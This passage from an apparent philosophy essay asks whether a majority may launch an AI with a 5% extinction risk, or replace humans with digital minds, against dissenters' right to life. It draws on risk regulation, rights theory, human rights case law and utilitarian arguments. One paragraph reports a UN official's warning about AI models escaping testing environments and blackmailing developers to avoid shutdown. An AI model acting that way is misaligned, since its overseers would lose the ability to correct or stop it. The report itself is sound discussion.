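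The expected number of deaths is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here the average is not itself a possible outcome, because either nobody dies or 8.2 billion people do. A government that chose 410 million people by lottery and shot them would expose each person to the same 5% risk, but it would be carrying out a plan to kill. The builders of the AI don't select anyone and don't want anyone to die. On the other hand, the lottery would leave 7.8 billion survivors, and the AI might leave none. Both plans have the same expected number of deaths, so anyone who thinks one is worse needs a reason other than that number.

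The more useful number for the right to life is each dissenter's risk of death, which is 1 in 20. For comparison, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggests in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a risk of death imposed on members of the public for the wider good of society becomes intolerable at about 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the regulator treats risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

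These limits are yearly, so the comparison depends on how long the danger from the AI lasts. If it is over within a year, the risk is 500 times the public limit. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the risk is about 50 times the limit each year. A person would have to live beside a chemical plant that just met the limit for about 500 years to run a 5% risk of dying from it.

The regulator also has a guideline that an accident killing 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance of disaster under the risky-build plan is much higher, and the death toll could be 164 million times as large.

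These limits are rules of thumb for factories and railways, and officials set them partly by looking at which risks people already tolerated. They don't establish how much risk violates a right. But if the plan's risk is this far above any plausible limit, the dissenters don't have to show exactly where the limit lies.

### Nozick on forbidding risks and paying for them

Nozick saw that risk was a problem for natural-rights theories, including his own. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks how improbable a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it no longer violates rights. People in Locke's tradition can't easily set a threshold for expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) and forbid only what exceeds it, because they think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Nozick admits that the tradition gives little guidance.

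He therefore considers a practical choice between forbidding risky acts and allowing them if the people responsible compensate their victims. Compensation works well for dented cars but badly for acts that people dread even when they know they will be paid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you, you would worry about it every day, and you would get nothing for the worry if your arm was never broken. Nobody can compensate a victim who has died, and if a risky AI killed everyone, the people who owed the money would be dead too.

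The majority could offer to pay the dissenters in advance, but some would refuse any sum. Nozick also objects to forced sales at a "fair" price, because a buyer who pays only enough to make up for the seller's loss keeps the whole profit from the exchange. A willing seller could have bargained for a share.

Nozick also thinks that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they stop. If others forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, they should compensate him, perhaps by paying for his taxis. Supporters of the AI might ask what the dissenters would owe them for blocking it. But Nozick limits this rule to ordinary activities that are important in most people's lives but unusually dangerous when a particular person does them, and he explicitly excludes playing Russian roulette on others. Building something that may kill everybody does not seem to be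 an ordinary activity in this sense. Still, a supporter who wants the AI because she is dying has an ordinary aim, and it would be decent of the dissenters to help pay for other medical research.

### Is there a right against risk itself?

Thomson distinguished between infringing a right and violating it. You infringe someone's right whenever you do what the right rules out, and you violate it if you also lack a good enough justification. Someone who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard infringes the owner's property right without violating it.

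Thomson doubted that people have a general right against risk. The philosopher David McCarthy defended one in 1997, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*. Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right helps explain why his view can permit driving. A driver infringes every pedestrian's right very slightly, and the need to get around justifies this. On this view, there is no threshold probability below which a risk doesn't matter. The justification has to get stronger as the risk grows, so the majority needs an extremely good one for a risk of one in 20.

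John Oberdiek, an American philosopher of law, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk takes away safe options even from people who never come to harm. If someone hides a trap on a path, the path is no longer a safe option, even for walkers who happen to miss the trap. Walkers who hear about the trap can choose another route, but a dissenter who hears about a risky AI can't move anywhere out of its reach.

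Oberdiek's account explains why the wrong happens at the launch and not at death. However, it bases the complaint on autonomy, and losing a safe option seems a mild way to describe what is bad about a 5% chance of dying. A dissenter who wants to appeal to the right to life would do better with McCarthy's view that the right not to be killed extends to the risk of being killed.

### Why driving is fair

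The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson agrees that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. He argued in 2003 that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to travel. People who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

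A risky AI doesn't fit into such a system, because the dissenters don't impose a similar risk on the supporters, and it wouldn't make sense to let them. If fourteen groups each took one independent gamble with a 5% chance of extinction, humanity would probably go extinct. Billions of people can drive every day without killing most of the population, but a society couldn't make gambles like this one a general practice.

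Hansson's test would allow the majority to take much smaller risks. If the AI had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about eight, and a dissenter would have little more reason to object than someone has to object to aeroplanes flying overhead. So a right against risk doesn't let each person veto every new technology, though it also doesn't allow a majority to treat a 5% risk as an ordinary one.

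Supporters can reply that the dissenters would share in the benefits if the AI worked. They can also argue that the gamble should be judged by each person's prospects beforehand, when everyone has a 95% chance of survival.

### Before or after the outcome

Contractualists disagree about when to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors use one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of staying completely healthy but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die.

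The second vaccine looks impermissible if we judge by the outcome, because each child who dies has a far stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But it may be in every child's interest if we judge beforehand, since a 1-in-1,000 risk of death could well be better than certain paralysis. Frick prefers to judge beforehand because he thinks we would otherwise have to forbid many ordinary activities that are a good bet for everybody but will certainly kill someone.

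He adds two safeguards. First, doctors could not use the same reasoning for a vaccine that was bound to fail in 1,000 children they could already identify, because it would never have been a good bet for those children. Second, if a plan has several stages, each stage must be justifiable to the people it affects. A government therefore couldn't choose the victims of deadly medical experiments by lottery and then justify the experiments to them by saying that the lottery had been a good bet.

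Neither safeguard stops the risky-build plan, because nobody knows beforehand who will die and no official later has to kill anyone. Frick's approach is therefore better for the plan's supporters than judging by the outcome. If the AI killed everyone, judging by the outcome would give all 8.2 billion people the same complaint, and nobody would have gained anything that could offset that complaint.

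But the plan would have to be a good bet for each person, not just on average. Frick's children will certainly die if the doctors do nothing, so even a risky vaccine is a good bet for them. Most dissenters, by contrast, are healthy and don't expect to die soon.

### Bostrom's surgery

Everybody dies eventually, though, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people who worry about AI tend to forget this. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

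In his simplest model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

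With a 5% risk of death, the launch would raise a person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 1,330. Even if successful AI added only 20 years, the launch would raise it from 40 years to 57, and there would still be a gain at any risk below 33%.

Bostrom also considers whether to wait until the AI is safer. In his basic model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, so another year is worth waiting only if it lowers the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points. His formula implies that with a 5% risk it is best to launch at once unless safety research is removing more than about 37% of the remaining risk per year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is a little over three years. Many of the waits are longer, but seldom decades, in versions of the model where people care less about the distant future or dislike risking their lives.

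He concludes that developers should move quickly towards the necessary capabilities and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he considers only the interests of people who already exist.

Supporters of replacement could use his figures to defend a risky launch. He puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, so the 410 million expected deaths from the launch equal less than seven years of ordinary deaths. If the AI prevented most ordinary deaths, the launch would soon have prevented more deaths than it caused, in expectation. This argument deserves serious consideration, and a 75-year-old with a weak heart might find it very persuasive.

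### A benefit is not consent

The majority has to show that its AI would provide this benefit. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that cures people, but the 70% have voted for a successor, which might not keep humans healthy for 1,400 years. If it took over the world and left people to live out ordinary lifespans, the dissenters would have faced a 5% risk of death without gaining any extra years.

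Even if the AI would cure everyone, each person has the right to decide whether to take the risk, just as a heart patient has the right to decide whether to have an operation. A surgeon who operated on a patient who had refused could not defend himself by showing that the operation raised the patient's life expectancy. Patients can use calculations like Bostrom's to decide for themselves, and some will reasonably decide against the operation. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

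The mathematician Olle Häggström is a real example of someone who refuses. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He has a great deal to gain from a launch in Bostrom's simple model, yet he finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. People may also care about things other than their own lifespans. In a discussion of the forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic said they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and the person who replied accepted that they have such preferences.

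Supporters have a good answer to the point about consent. A patient who refuses an operation gives up only his own cure, but dissenters who block the AI also prevent everyone else from getting one, and some supporters will die as a result. The comparison with surgery therefore suits neither side very well, because a single decision about the AI applies to all 8.2 billion people.

Much then depends on the distinction between killing and letting die. If Foot is right that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, supporters may not gamble with the dissenters' lives to lengthen their own. The dissenters would be refusing to join a rescue, not killing the people who need it. Someone who agrees with Rachels that the distinction doesn't matter in itself will be much more inclined to compare expected deaths, and on Bostrom's assumptions that comparison favours the launch.

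### The old and the young

The gamble also isn't equally good for everyone. The table shows how many years of life people of different ages would lose on average from a 5% risk of death, and how many extra years a successful AI would have to give them to make up for it. It uses rounded figures for the years they have left.

| Age | Years left without AI | Expected years lost to the risk | Extra years needed to break even |
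|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the AI offers centuries of extra life, a child, a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old all gain on average. If it offers two extra years, the 80-year-old still gains a lot, the 40-year-old roughly breaks even and the child loses.

They differ even more about when to launch. Suppose that ten years of research would cut the danger from 5% to 1%. A healthy child in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in that time, so should wait. The 80-year-old would probably die before the launch. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict, and that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour speed, and rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life.

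Christiano might leave the decision to a majority if the risk fell on everyone alike. Here everyone has the same probability of dying, but a child would lose 70 years of life and an 80-year-old would lose eight. Children have the most to lose and can't vote. These unequal losses make it harder to meet Hansson's condition that the risk benefit the person exposed to it, or Frick's condition that it be a good bet for each person separately.

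### The law on foreseeable threats

In paragraph 7 of General Comment No. 36, the Human Rights Committee says that states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they may violate Article 6 of the ICCPR even if the threats never cause a death. A government could therefore violate the article as soon as a risky AI is launched, and a dissenter wouldn't have to wait for somebody to die before claiming a violation.

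The AI's builders do not intend to kill, so the main question is whether the state did enough to prevent deaths, rather than whether a killing was arbitrary. The duty to protect life (paragraphs 18 and 21) doesn't require measures that burden the state disproportionately, and a government might argue that giving up an immensely valuable technology would do so. That argument is plausible when the risk is remote, but it is hard to think of a burden that would be disproportionate to a one-in-20 chance of killing the entire population.

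The Committee also says, in paragraph 16, that procedures for activities that may cause deaths, such as protocols for administering new drugs, need a basis in law and effective safeguards. No regulator would approve a pill for general use in healthy people if it killed one in 20 of them, let alone allow it to be given to everyone through the water supply.

The duty also covers people abroad (paragraph 22), so a dissenter in Peru has something like a claim against a country that lets a company build the AI, even if Peru's government wants no involvement in it.

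Since the ballot in the hypothetical vote states the risk, the government can't claim that the risk was unforeseeable. Real governments could more easily make that claim, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. Two lines of cases under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights show how judges deal with that kind of doubt. These cases don't bind the Human Rights Committee, but the Committee and the European Court of Human Rights often reason in similar ways.

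### A teacher with a gun

*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a schoolteacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of warning signs, the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have stopped him. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities violate the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk to the life" of identified people and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It found no violation because the police had not had enough evidence of such a risk.

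A 5% risk can be "real" in this sense. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care* (2012), a hospital had allowed a psychiatric patient two days' home leave, during which she killed herself. Expert evidence put the risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third. The UK Supreme Court found the risk real and immediate and held that the hospital had failed in its duty to protect her life.

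But the *Osman* test covers people whom the authorities can identify as in danger, like a particular pupil or patient, and a threat to everyone doesn't single anybody out. It would be strange if a government had to protect one man from a gunman but could ignore a danger to the whole population. The same European court has since dealt with a roughly similar danger.

### Three million people and a land of fires

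From at least 1988, criminal gangs, businesses and ordinary residents dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the countryside around Naples. The area, known locally as the *Terra dei Fuochi* (Land of Fires), covers 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, records that a parliamentary inquiry had already warned about the dumping in 1996. The inquiry cited a local health report that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities.

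Italy's government argued that nobody had proved that the pollution made any particular applicant ill. The European Court of Human Rights held that the applicants didn't need to prove this. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which counted as imminent because the applicants had lived for years in places that Italy itself had listed as polluted. The court said that scientific uncertainty about the effects on one person's health did not remove the state's duty to protect that person, which included investigating the danger.

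The court found that Italy had violated the right to life by responding too slowly and without a coherent plan. According to *Putting Out Fires* (2025), by the London barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building, this was the court's first such finding in a case about environmental pollution.

The judgment helps dissenters because it lets people complain about a danger they share with millions of others. Some applicants lost because they could not show that they lived in the affected municipalities, but an AI that could kill everyone would endanger people wherever they lived. Also, Italy had only failed to stop other people's crimes, whereas a government that carried out the 70% vote would create or authorise the danger.

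The judgment is less helpful when the existence of the danger is itself uncertain. Nobody in the case denied that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, and the doubt was about whether they had harmed these particular residents. An AI that killed everyone would clearly have harmed each dissenter, but people dispute whether that danger exists at all. A government could therefore accept everything the judges said about Naples and still insist that nobody has shown that a superintelligence would kill anyone.

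### Must states regulate before the science is settled?

Three law professors in Hong Kong have tried to close this gap. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but they generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be irreversible.
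2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. This principle began in environmental law but now applies to public health and dangerous technologies as well.
4. Human rights bodies have built precaution into the state's duty to protect life.
5. States must therefore assess the danger continually, license and supervise AI development, and make developers answerable for harm.

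The weakest step is probably the third. Druzin and colleagues cite the authorities against it in their footnotes. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel said that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general principle of international law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks that in general international law precaution applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but the International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute about pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

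Some of the evidence for the fourth step also doesn't fully support it. General Comment No. 36 endorses a precautionary approach, but in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. Druzin and colleagues cite the Torres Strait Islanders' case to show that a threat 10 to 15 years away can count, but that delay was one reason most of the Committee found no violation of Article 6.

That reasoning might help the dissenters. Australia could keep building sea walls as the water rose and see whether they worked. If an AI turned out to be lethal after its launch, there might be no time to correct anything, so all protective action would have to come before the launch.

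Critics also object to precaution itself. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has complained that a strong version is paralysing because it forbids both regulation and inaction. Bostrom's argument shows how this could happen with AI. If precaution means avoiding irreversible harm, supporters can say that 170,000 irreversible deaths a day are a reason to hurry. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The AI also threatens to end the human population, unlike the 170,000 daily deaths.

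If the risk really were 5%, the dissenters could rely on an ordinary duty to deal with foreseeable threats and would hardly need the precautionary principle. That principle matters when the government puts the risk at one in a million, its critics put it at one in five, and no experiment can safely settle the disagreement.

### The UN's human rights chief

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He said that AI that escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful. Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during testing, according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

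Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety before it is too late. At a minimum, he wanted countries that host AI or supply its developers to agree on red lines, along with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He also said he would write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

A speech by the High Commissioner doesn't create legal duties. Türk didn't say how much risk would cross a red line, though a 5% chance of extinction is clearly incompatible with a cast-iron guarantee. He also didn't discuss what should happen if most people wanted to cross that line. But his warning makes it harder for a government to claim later that it could not have foreseen the threat.

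Dissenters would need a court to act quickly, because an order made after a fatal launch would be useless. In the Naples case, the dumping had begun about four decades before the judges gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy, set up independent monitoring and inform the public. The dissenters' best hope would be the European Court of Human Rights' power to tell a government to hold off while it considers a case, which it can use if the applicants face irreparable harm. But the court can give such orders only to the Council of Europe's 46 member states, which do not include the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

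## Could the value of AI successors outweigh the right to life?

If a risky AI killed everyone, it might leave behind far more minds than it destroyed, and they might live much better lives than we do. A supporter of replacement could argue that this would make up for the deaths, even if the majority had planned them. The argument has four steps:

1. Artificial minds can be conscious and can have lives worth living.
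2. The resources that keep one human alive could support many artificial minds, or a few that are far happier than any human.
3. An outcome is better if it contains more well-being in total, whoever has it.
4. It is right to bring about the best outcome available, even by killing people.

The first two steps are predictions about technology and consciousness. They may be false, but dissenters can't rely on that, so anyone who defends the dissenters' right to life should have an answer to the third or fourth step.

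### Utility monsters and digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objects to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more well-being from anything other people give up than they lose. Maximising total well-being would then require sacrificing all of us to the monster, which Nozick considered unacceptable.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers might one day build such creatures. They prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Among the ways in which a digital mind could become one are these:

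- **Copying.** A human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to grow up. Software can make a complete adult mind as soon as there is a computer to run it.
- **Cheap living.** If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed.** A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience thousands of years of life in one calendar year.
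- **Pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, but no single meal matters that much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and designers could correct the imbalance.
- **Easy wishes.** If well-being consists in getting what you want, a mind that wanted only for at least fourteen stars to exist would be very cheap to satisfy.

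The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish a single being that outweighs us from a large population that does so collectively. The distinction matters to anyone who refuses to add up different people's interests. Under Scanlon's contractualism, a trillion digital minds with ordinary lives can't combine their complaints to outweigh one human's. But a single mind with a thousand times more to lose than a human might have a stronger complaint.

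Some philosophers think a being could also have a higher moral status than humans, in the way that many people think humans have a higher status than cats. Nozick considered this too, imagining visitors from another planet who grow through every stage of moral development our psychologists know and then through fourteen more. They can't explain the later stages to us, but they claim to have learned in them that they may sacrifice us for their own good. Nozick didn't say whether we should believe them, though he pointed out that a later stage isn't always a better one, since senility also comes late. A human majority that wanted to kill dissenters would be in a weaker position than these visitors, because it could only predict that higher beings would exist and would approve.

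### What Shiller proposes for living people

Derek Shiller argues for replacement more directly than almost any other philosopher, but he does not support killing anyone. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) rests on what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Under this principle, we should make the people of the future much better off whenever that would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice also changes who is born.

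Shiller supports this principle by comparing it with a more familiar one. Most people think it is wrong to damage the climate for our own small gain, even though our choices about energy also affect who will be born. He thinks that if we have reason not to make the future worse, it is hard to explain why we would have no reason to make it better. Human lives are far from ideal, because we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He concludes that if artificial creatures could live much better lives on the same resources, we should leave the resources to them.

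He rules out suicide and forcing replacement on existing people against their wishes. Humanity would end as people had artificial children instead of natural ones, or as each generation became much smaller than the last. He wouldn't bar anyone from having natural children, so dissenters would keep their lives and could still have families. He would also accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity. He leaves open whether replacement is an obligation and says only that it would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

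The principle might not protect her without these limits. Shiller takes it to require that humanity could die out in relative comfort. But a supporter might weigh the cost against the benefit, and even billions of deaths could then seem a "comparatively" low cost if the artificial population were large enough. Shiller's refusal to force anyone is therefore important to her protection, and a majority that ignored it could not claim his support.

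### Killing everyone for a small improvement

Total utilitarians believe an act is right if no alternative would lead to more well-being after subtracting suffering. They recognise no constraint against killing. The philosopher Simon Knutsson examines what follows from this in *The world destruction argument* (2019).

The world destruction argument is an old objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. If someone could painlessly kill everyone, nobody would suffer again, so a negative utilitarian would seem to have a duty to do it. Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, replies that total utilitarianism, which is more popular, is at least as vulnerable. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everybody and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater.

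Total utilitarianism could require killing everyone for a 1% gain in total well-being. Suppose that 8.2 billion people each have a well-being of 100, and that a killer could replace them with 8.2 billion machines at 101. If nothing else changed, the theory would make the killing obligatory. It would also do so in another of Knutsson's cases, where the victims already live in a paradise without any suffering.

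One utilitarian reply is that the conclusion is less shocking than it sounds. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every twinkling light is a blissful robot, and he thinks we should step down in favour of such beings. But Knutsson adds that he knows of nothing Tännsjö has written in favour of killing us to make room for them. Even if the image might persuade some people not to have children, it gives them no reason to kill people who disagree.

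A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results, because victims would resist and an AI built to create happiness might create vast suffering instead. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach would be best from a total utilitarian point of view. This gives a utilitarian a good reason to leave dissenters alone today, but it makes their safety depend on how likely killing them is to backfire. Knutsson writes about individual killers, who would have much more opposition to fear than a majority that controlled every army.

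Utilitarians can also say that people should follow firm rules against killing instead of calculating case by case, because people who calculate make terrible mistakes. Knutsson answers that, by the utilitarian standard, the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results. He also thinks utilitarians are most likely to want someone to calculate when the stakes are this enormous. The second point is less convincing, since enormous stakes also make self-deception more dangerous. But the first is enough to show that, under utilitarianism, only a useful rule would protect a dissenter, which is weaker protection than a claim not to be killed.

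Hendrycks (*Eigenism*, 2026) blames the problem on giving everyone's well-being equal weight. He proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by that being's connectedness to the agent, then add up the results. Connectedness depends on how much of the agent's distinctive pattern of memories, relationships and traits the being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern divide the credit for it, so the weights add up to no more than one. A trillion identical copies of a happy mind therefore count for no more than one copy would.

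Hendrycks's formula is a clever way to stop large numbers from deciding every case. But it describes what an agent has reason to care about, and dissenters need a protection that binds people who don't care about them. A supporter who felt closer to a favourite AI than to strangers in the outvoted 30% could use the same formula to give those strangers hardly any weight.

### How many lives would be enough?

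People who believe in constraints on killing disagree about whether the constraints ever give way. Absolutists think they never do. Threshold deontologists think a constraint holds until respecting it would have terrible enough consequences, after which the consequences decide. Their view can be written as a rule:

*Killing N innocent people is permissible only if the good secured is greater than T × N.*

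If we measure the good in lives, T is the number of lives that must be at stake for each person killed. The other two views fit the same rule with different values of T, as long as we treat all lives as equally good.

| View | T | Lives at stake needed to kill one person | Lives at stake needed to kill 2.4 billion dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (total utilitarianism) | 1 | More than 1 | More than 2.4 billion |
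| Threshold, for example | 1,000 | More than 1,000 | More than 2.4 trillion |
| Absolute constraint | Infinite | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Suppose that killing the 2.4 billion dissenters would make room for 100 billion digital minds, and that each new life counts as a life secured. A total utilitarian would approve, because 100 billion is more than 2.4 billion. Someone who set T at 1,000 would refuse, because that threshold requires 2.4 trillion lives. But if the killing made room for 10 trillion digital minds, it would pass that threshold, and only a higher threshold or an absolute constraint would forbid it.

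Some estimates are much larger than 10 trillion. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites calculations that the universe could hold at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. To protect 2.4 billion dissenters from being outweighed by that many digital people, T would have to be at least 4 × 10⁴⁸, which would make the threshold practically the same as absolutism.

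A compromise seems to avoid this conflict. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian should find the split almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans should find it almost as good as getting everything themselves, because digital minds could make the economy so large that 0.01% of it would be a fortune. Shulman and Bostrom recommend making such a compromise more likely, partly as a hedge against moral error.

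This is sensible advice for a negotiation, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who used the threshold rule and counted every possible life. If the number of lives is proportional to resources, 0.01% of the resources would still support 10⁵⁴ of the 10⁵⁸ possible lives. With T at 1,000, the rule would therefore allow the majority to kill the dissenters just to recover that 0.01%.

### Does creating happy beings prevent a loss?

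These calculations treat creating a life as equal to saving one. Threshold deontologists usually have in mind cases where the people to be saved already exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless someone tortures an innocent person. Those million people will lose their lives if the device goes off, whereas no digital mind loses anything if nobody creates the digital minds.

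If only lives saved count towards the threshold, killing dissenters to make room for new minds secures zero good, because it saves nobody. Zero is not greater than T × N for any value of T, so the killing fails the test even when T is 1. Whether the majority has an overwhelming case or none therefore depends on what counts towards the threshold.

Philosophers disagree about whether the value of AI successors could outweigh the right to life. Torres distinguishes people who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves from people who think it is also bad because of the loss of all the value that could have existed afterwards. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage took the second position when they wrote that the absence of future generations would be worse than the billions of painful deaths extinction might involve. Torres, who takes the first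 position, points out that nearly everyone, including most of those who would welcome extinction, agrees that killing people against their will is bad. But someone can agree that killing dissenters would be bad and still think that the value of AI successors would outweigh it.

Giving new lives a smaller weight doesn't protect the dissenters either. If each new life counted for only a billionth of a life saved, 10⁵⁸ new lives would still be worth 10⁴⁹ lives saved, far more than 2.4 trillion. A threshold deontologist who wants to spare the dissenters has to say that new lives don't count towards the threshold at all.

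Suppose that killing a hermit would free enough land for a village where 1,001 happy people would be born over the next few centuries. Hardly anyone thinks this would make the killing permissible, but many people would at least hesitate to condemn it if it were the only way to save 1,001 people from drowning. The drowning people have lives to lose and could complain if others let them die, whereas the villagers will never exist unless someone kills the hermit. Even philosophers who think that possible people have claims usually consider those claims weaker. Knutsson similarly observes that killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, while producing extra happiness does not seem a sufficient reason to kill.

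On this position, we can still have strong reasons to look after people who will exist, including by protecting them from climate change, and even some reason to create happy people. We just aren't allowed to kill in order to create them. The position therefore doesn't imply that future people are worthless, though a critic may say it does.

### Where should the threshold be?

Even if only lives saved count, any value chosen for T looks arbitrary, since it is hard to say why it should be 1,000 and not 900 or 2,000. Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, describes the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are hopelessly ad hoc, added in desperation to avoid counterexamples.

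A defender can reply that many real distinctions have vague boundaries. Nobody knows on which day a child becomes an adult, but a toddler is a child and a 40-year-old is not. Similarly, it may be clear that saving two people doesn't justify killing one and that saving a billion does. This is a fair answer for someone facing a single emergency, but it works less well for a society that has to write T into law, because a majority that wanted the dissenters dead would have a strong incentive to choose a low number.

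Alexander also found a strange result at the boundary, where endangering one more person can make a wrongful killing permissible. Suppose T is 1,000 and exactly 1,000 people are trapped in a mine. Killing one innocent person would save them, but it is not permissible because more than 1,000 people must be at stake. If somebody pushes another person into the mine solely to exceed that number, the killing becomes permissible and would save everyone trapped there.

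The trick would be even easier if new lives counted. A majority that fell short of the threshold could reach it just by announcing plans for a larger population of successors, without pushing anybody into a mine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version of threshold deontology in which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes far more to justify stepping on a baby than stepping on a snail. This seems more reasonable than a single fixed threshold. But it may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism in which people give extra weight to the harm they do themselves. The dissenters' claim to life might then be only a heavy consideration against replacement rather than a right.

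### Refusing to kill one person to save billions

An absolutist avoids these problems by never allowing the killing, but must then forbid it even when far more people will die as a result. If a virus would kill everyone else on Earth unless somebody killed its one carrier, who is innocent and immune, an absolutist would have to let more than 8 billion people die. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but most people would find it hard to agree with him here.

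Some philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider doing such a thing. Bernard Williams thought situations like this lie beyond morality, and that we simply act in them. Neither view is much help to an official who has an hour to decide what to do about the carrier.

Nozick leaves open whether rights can ever be overridden, despite his reputation for treating them as absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that there is "no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others", but in a footnote he asks whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises him for moving from the idea that constraints hold to some extent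 to the idea that they hold entirely. The criticism seems right about his main argument, which rests on the separateness of people. The fact that people are separate doesn't show that the deaths of 8 billion others could never matter more than one person's.

Dissenters can object to being killed without claiming that the right to life is absolute. A virus that would kill billions of people is a catastrophic moral horror if anything is, but a universe without digital minds is not. As far as anyone knows, the universe has lacked them for almost fourteen billion years, and their absence has wronged nobody. So a person can agree to kill the virus's carrier and still refuse to kill a single dissenter to make room for successors.

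Supporters would have a better argument if killing the dissenters would save existing people from death, or stop the torture of people who were going to exist anyway. There would then be real victims to save, and the size of T would matter. But the majority would have to show that these victims were in danger and that only killing the dissenters could help them.

### When the AIs already exist

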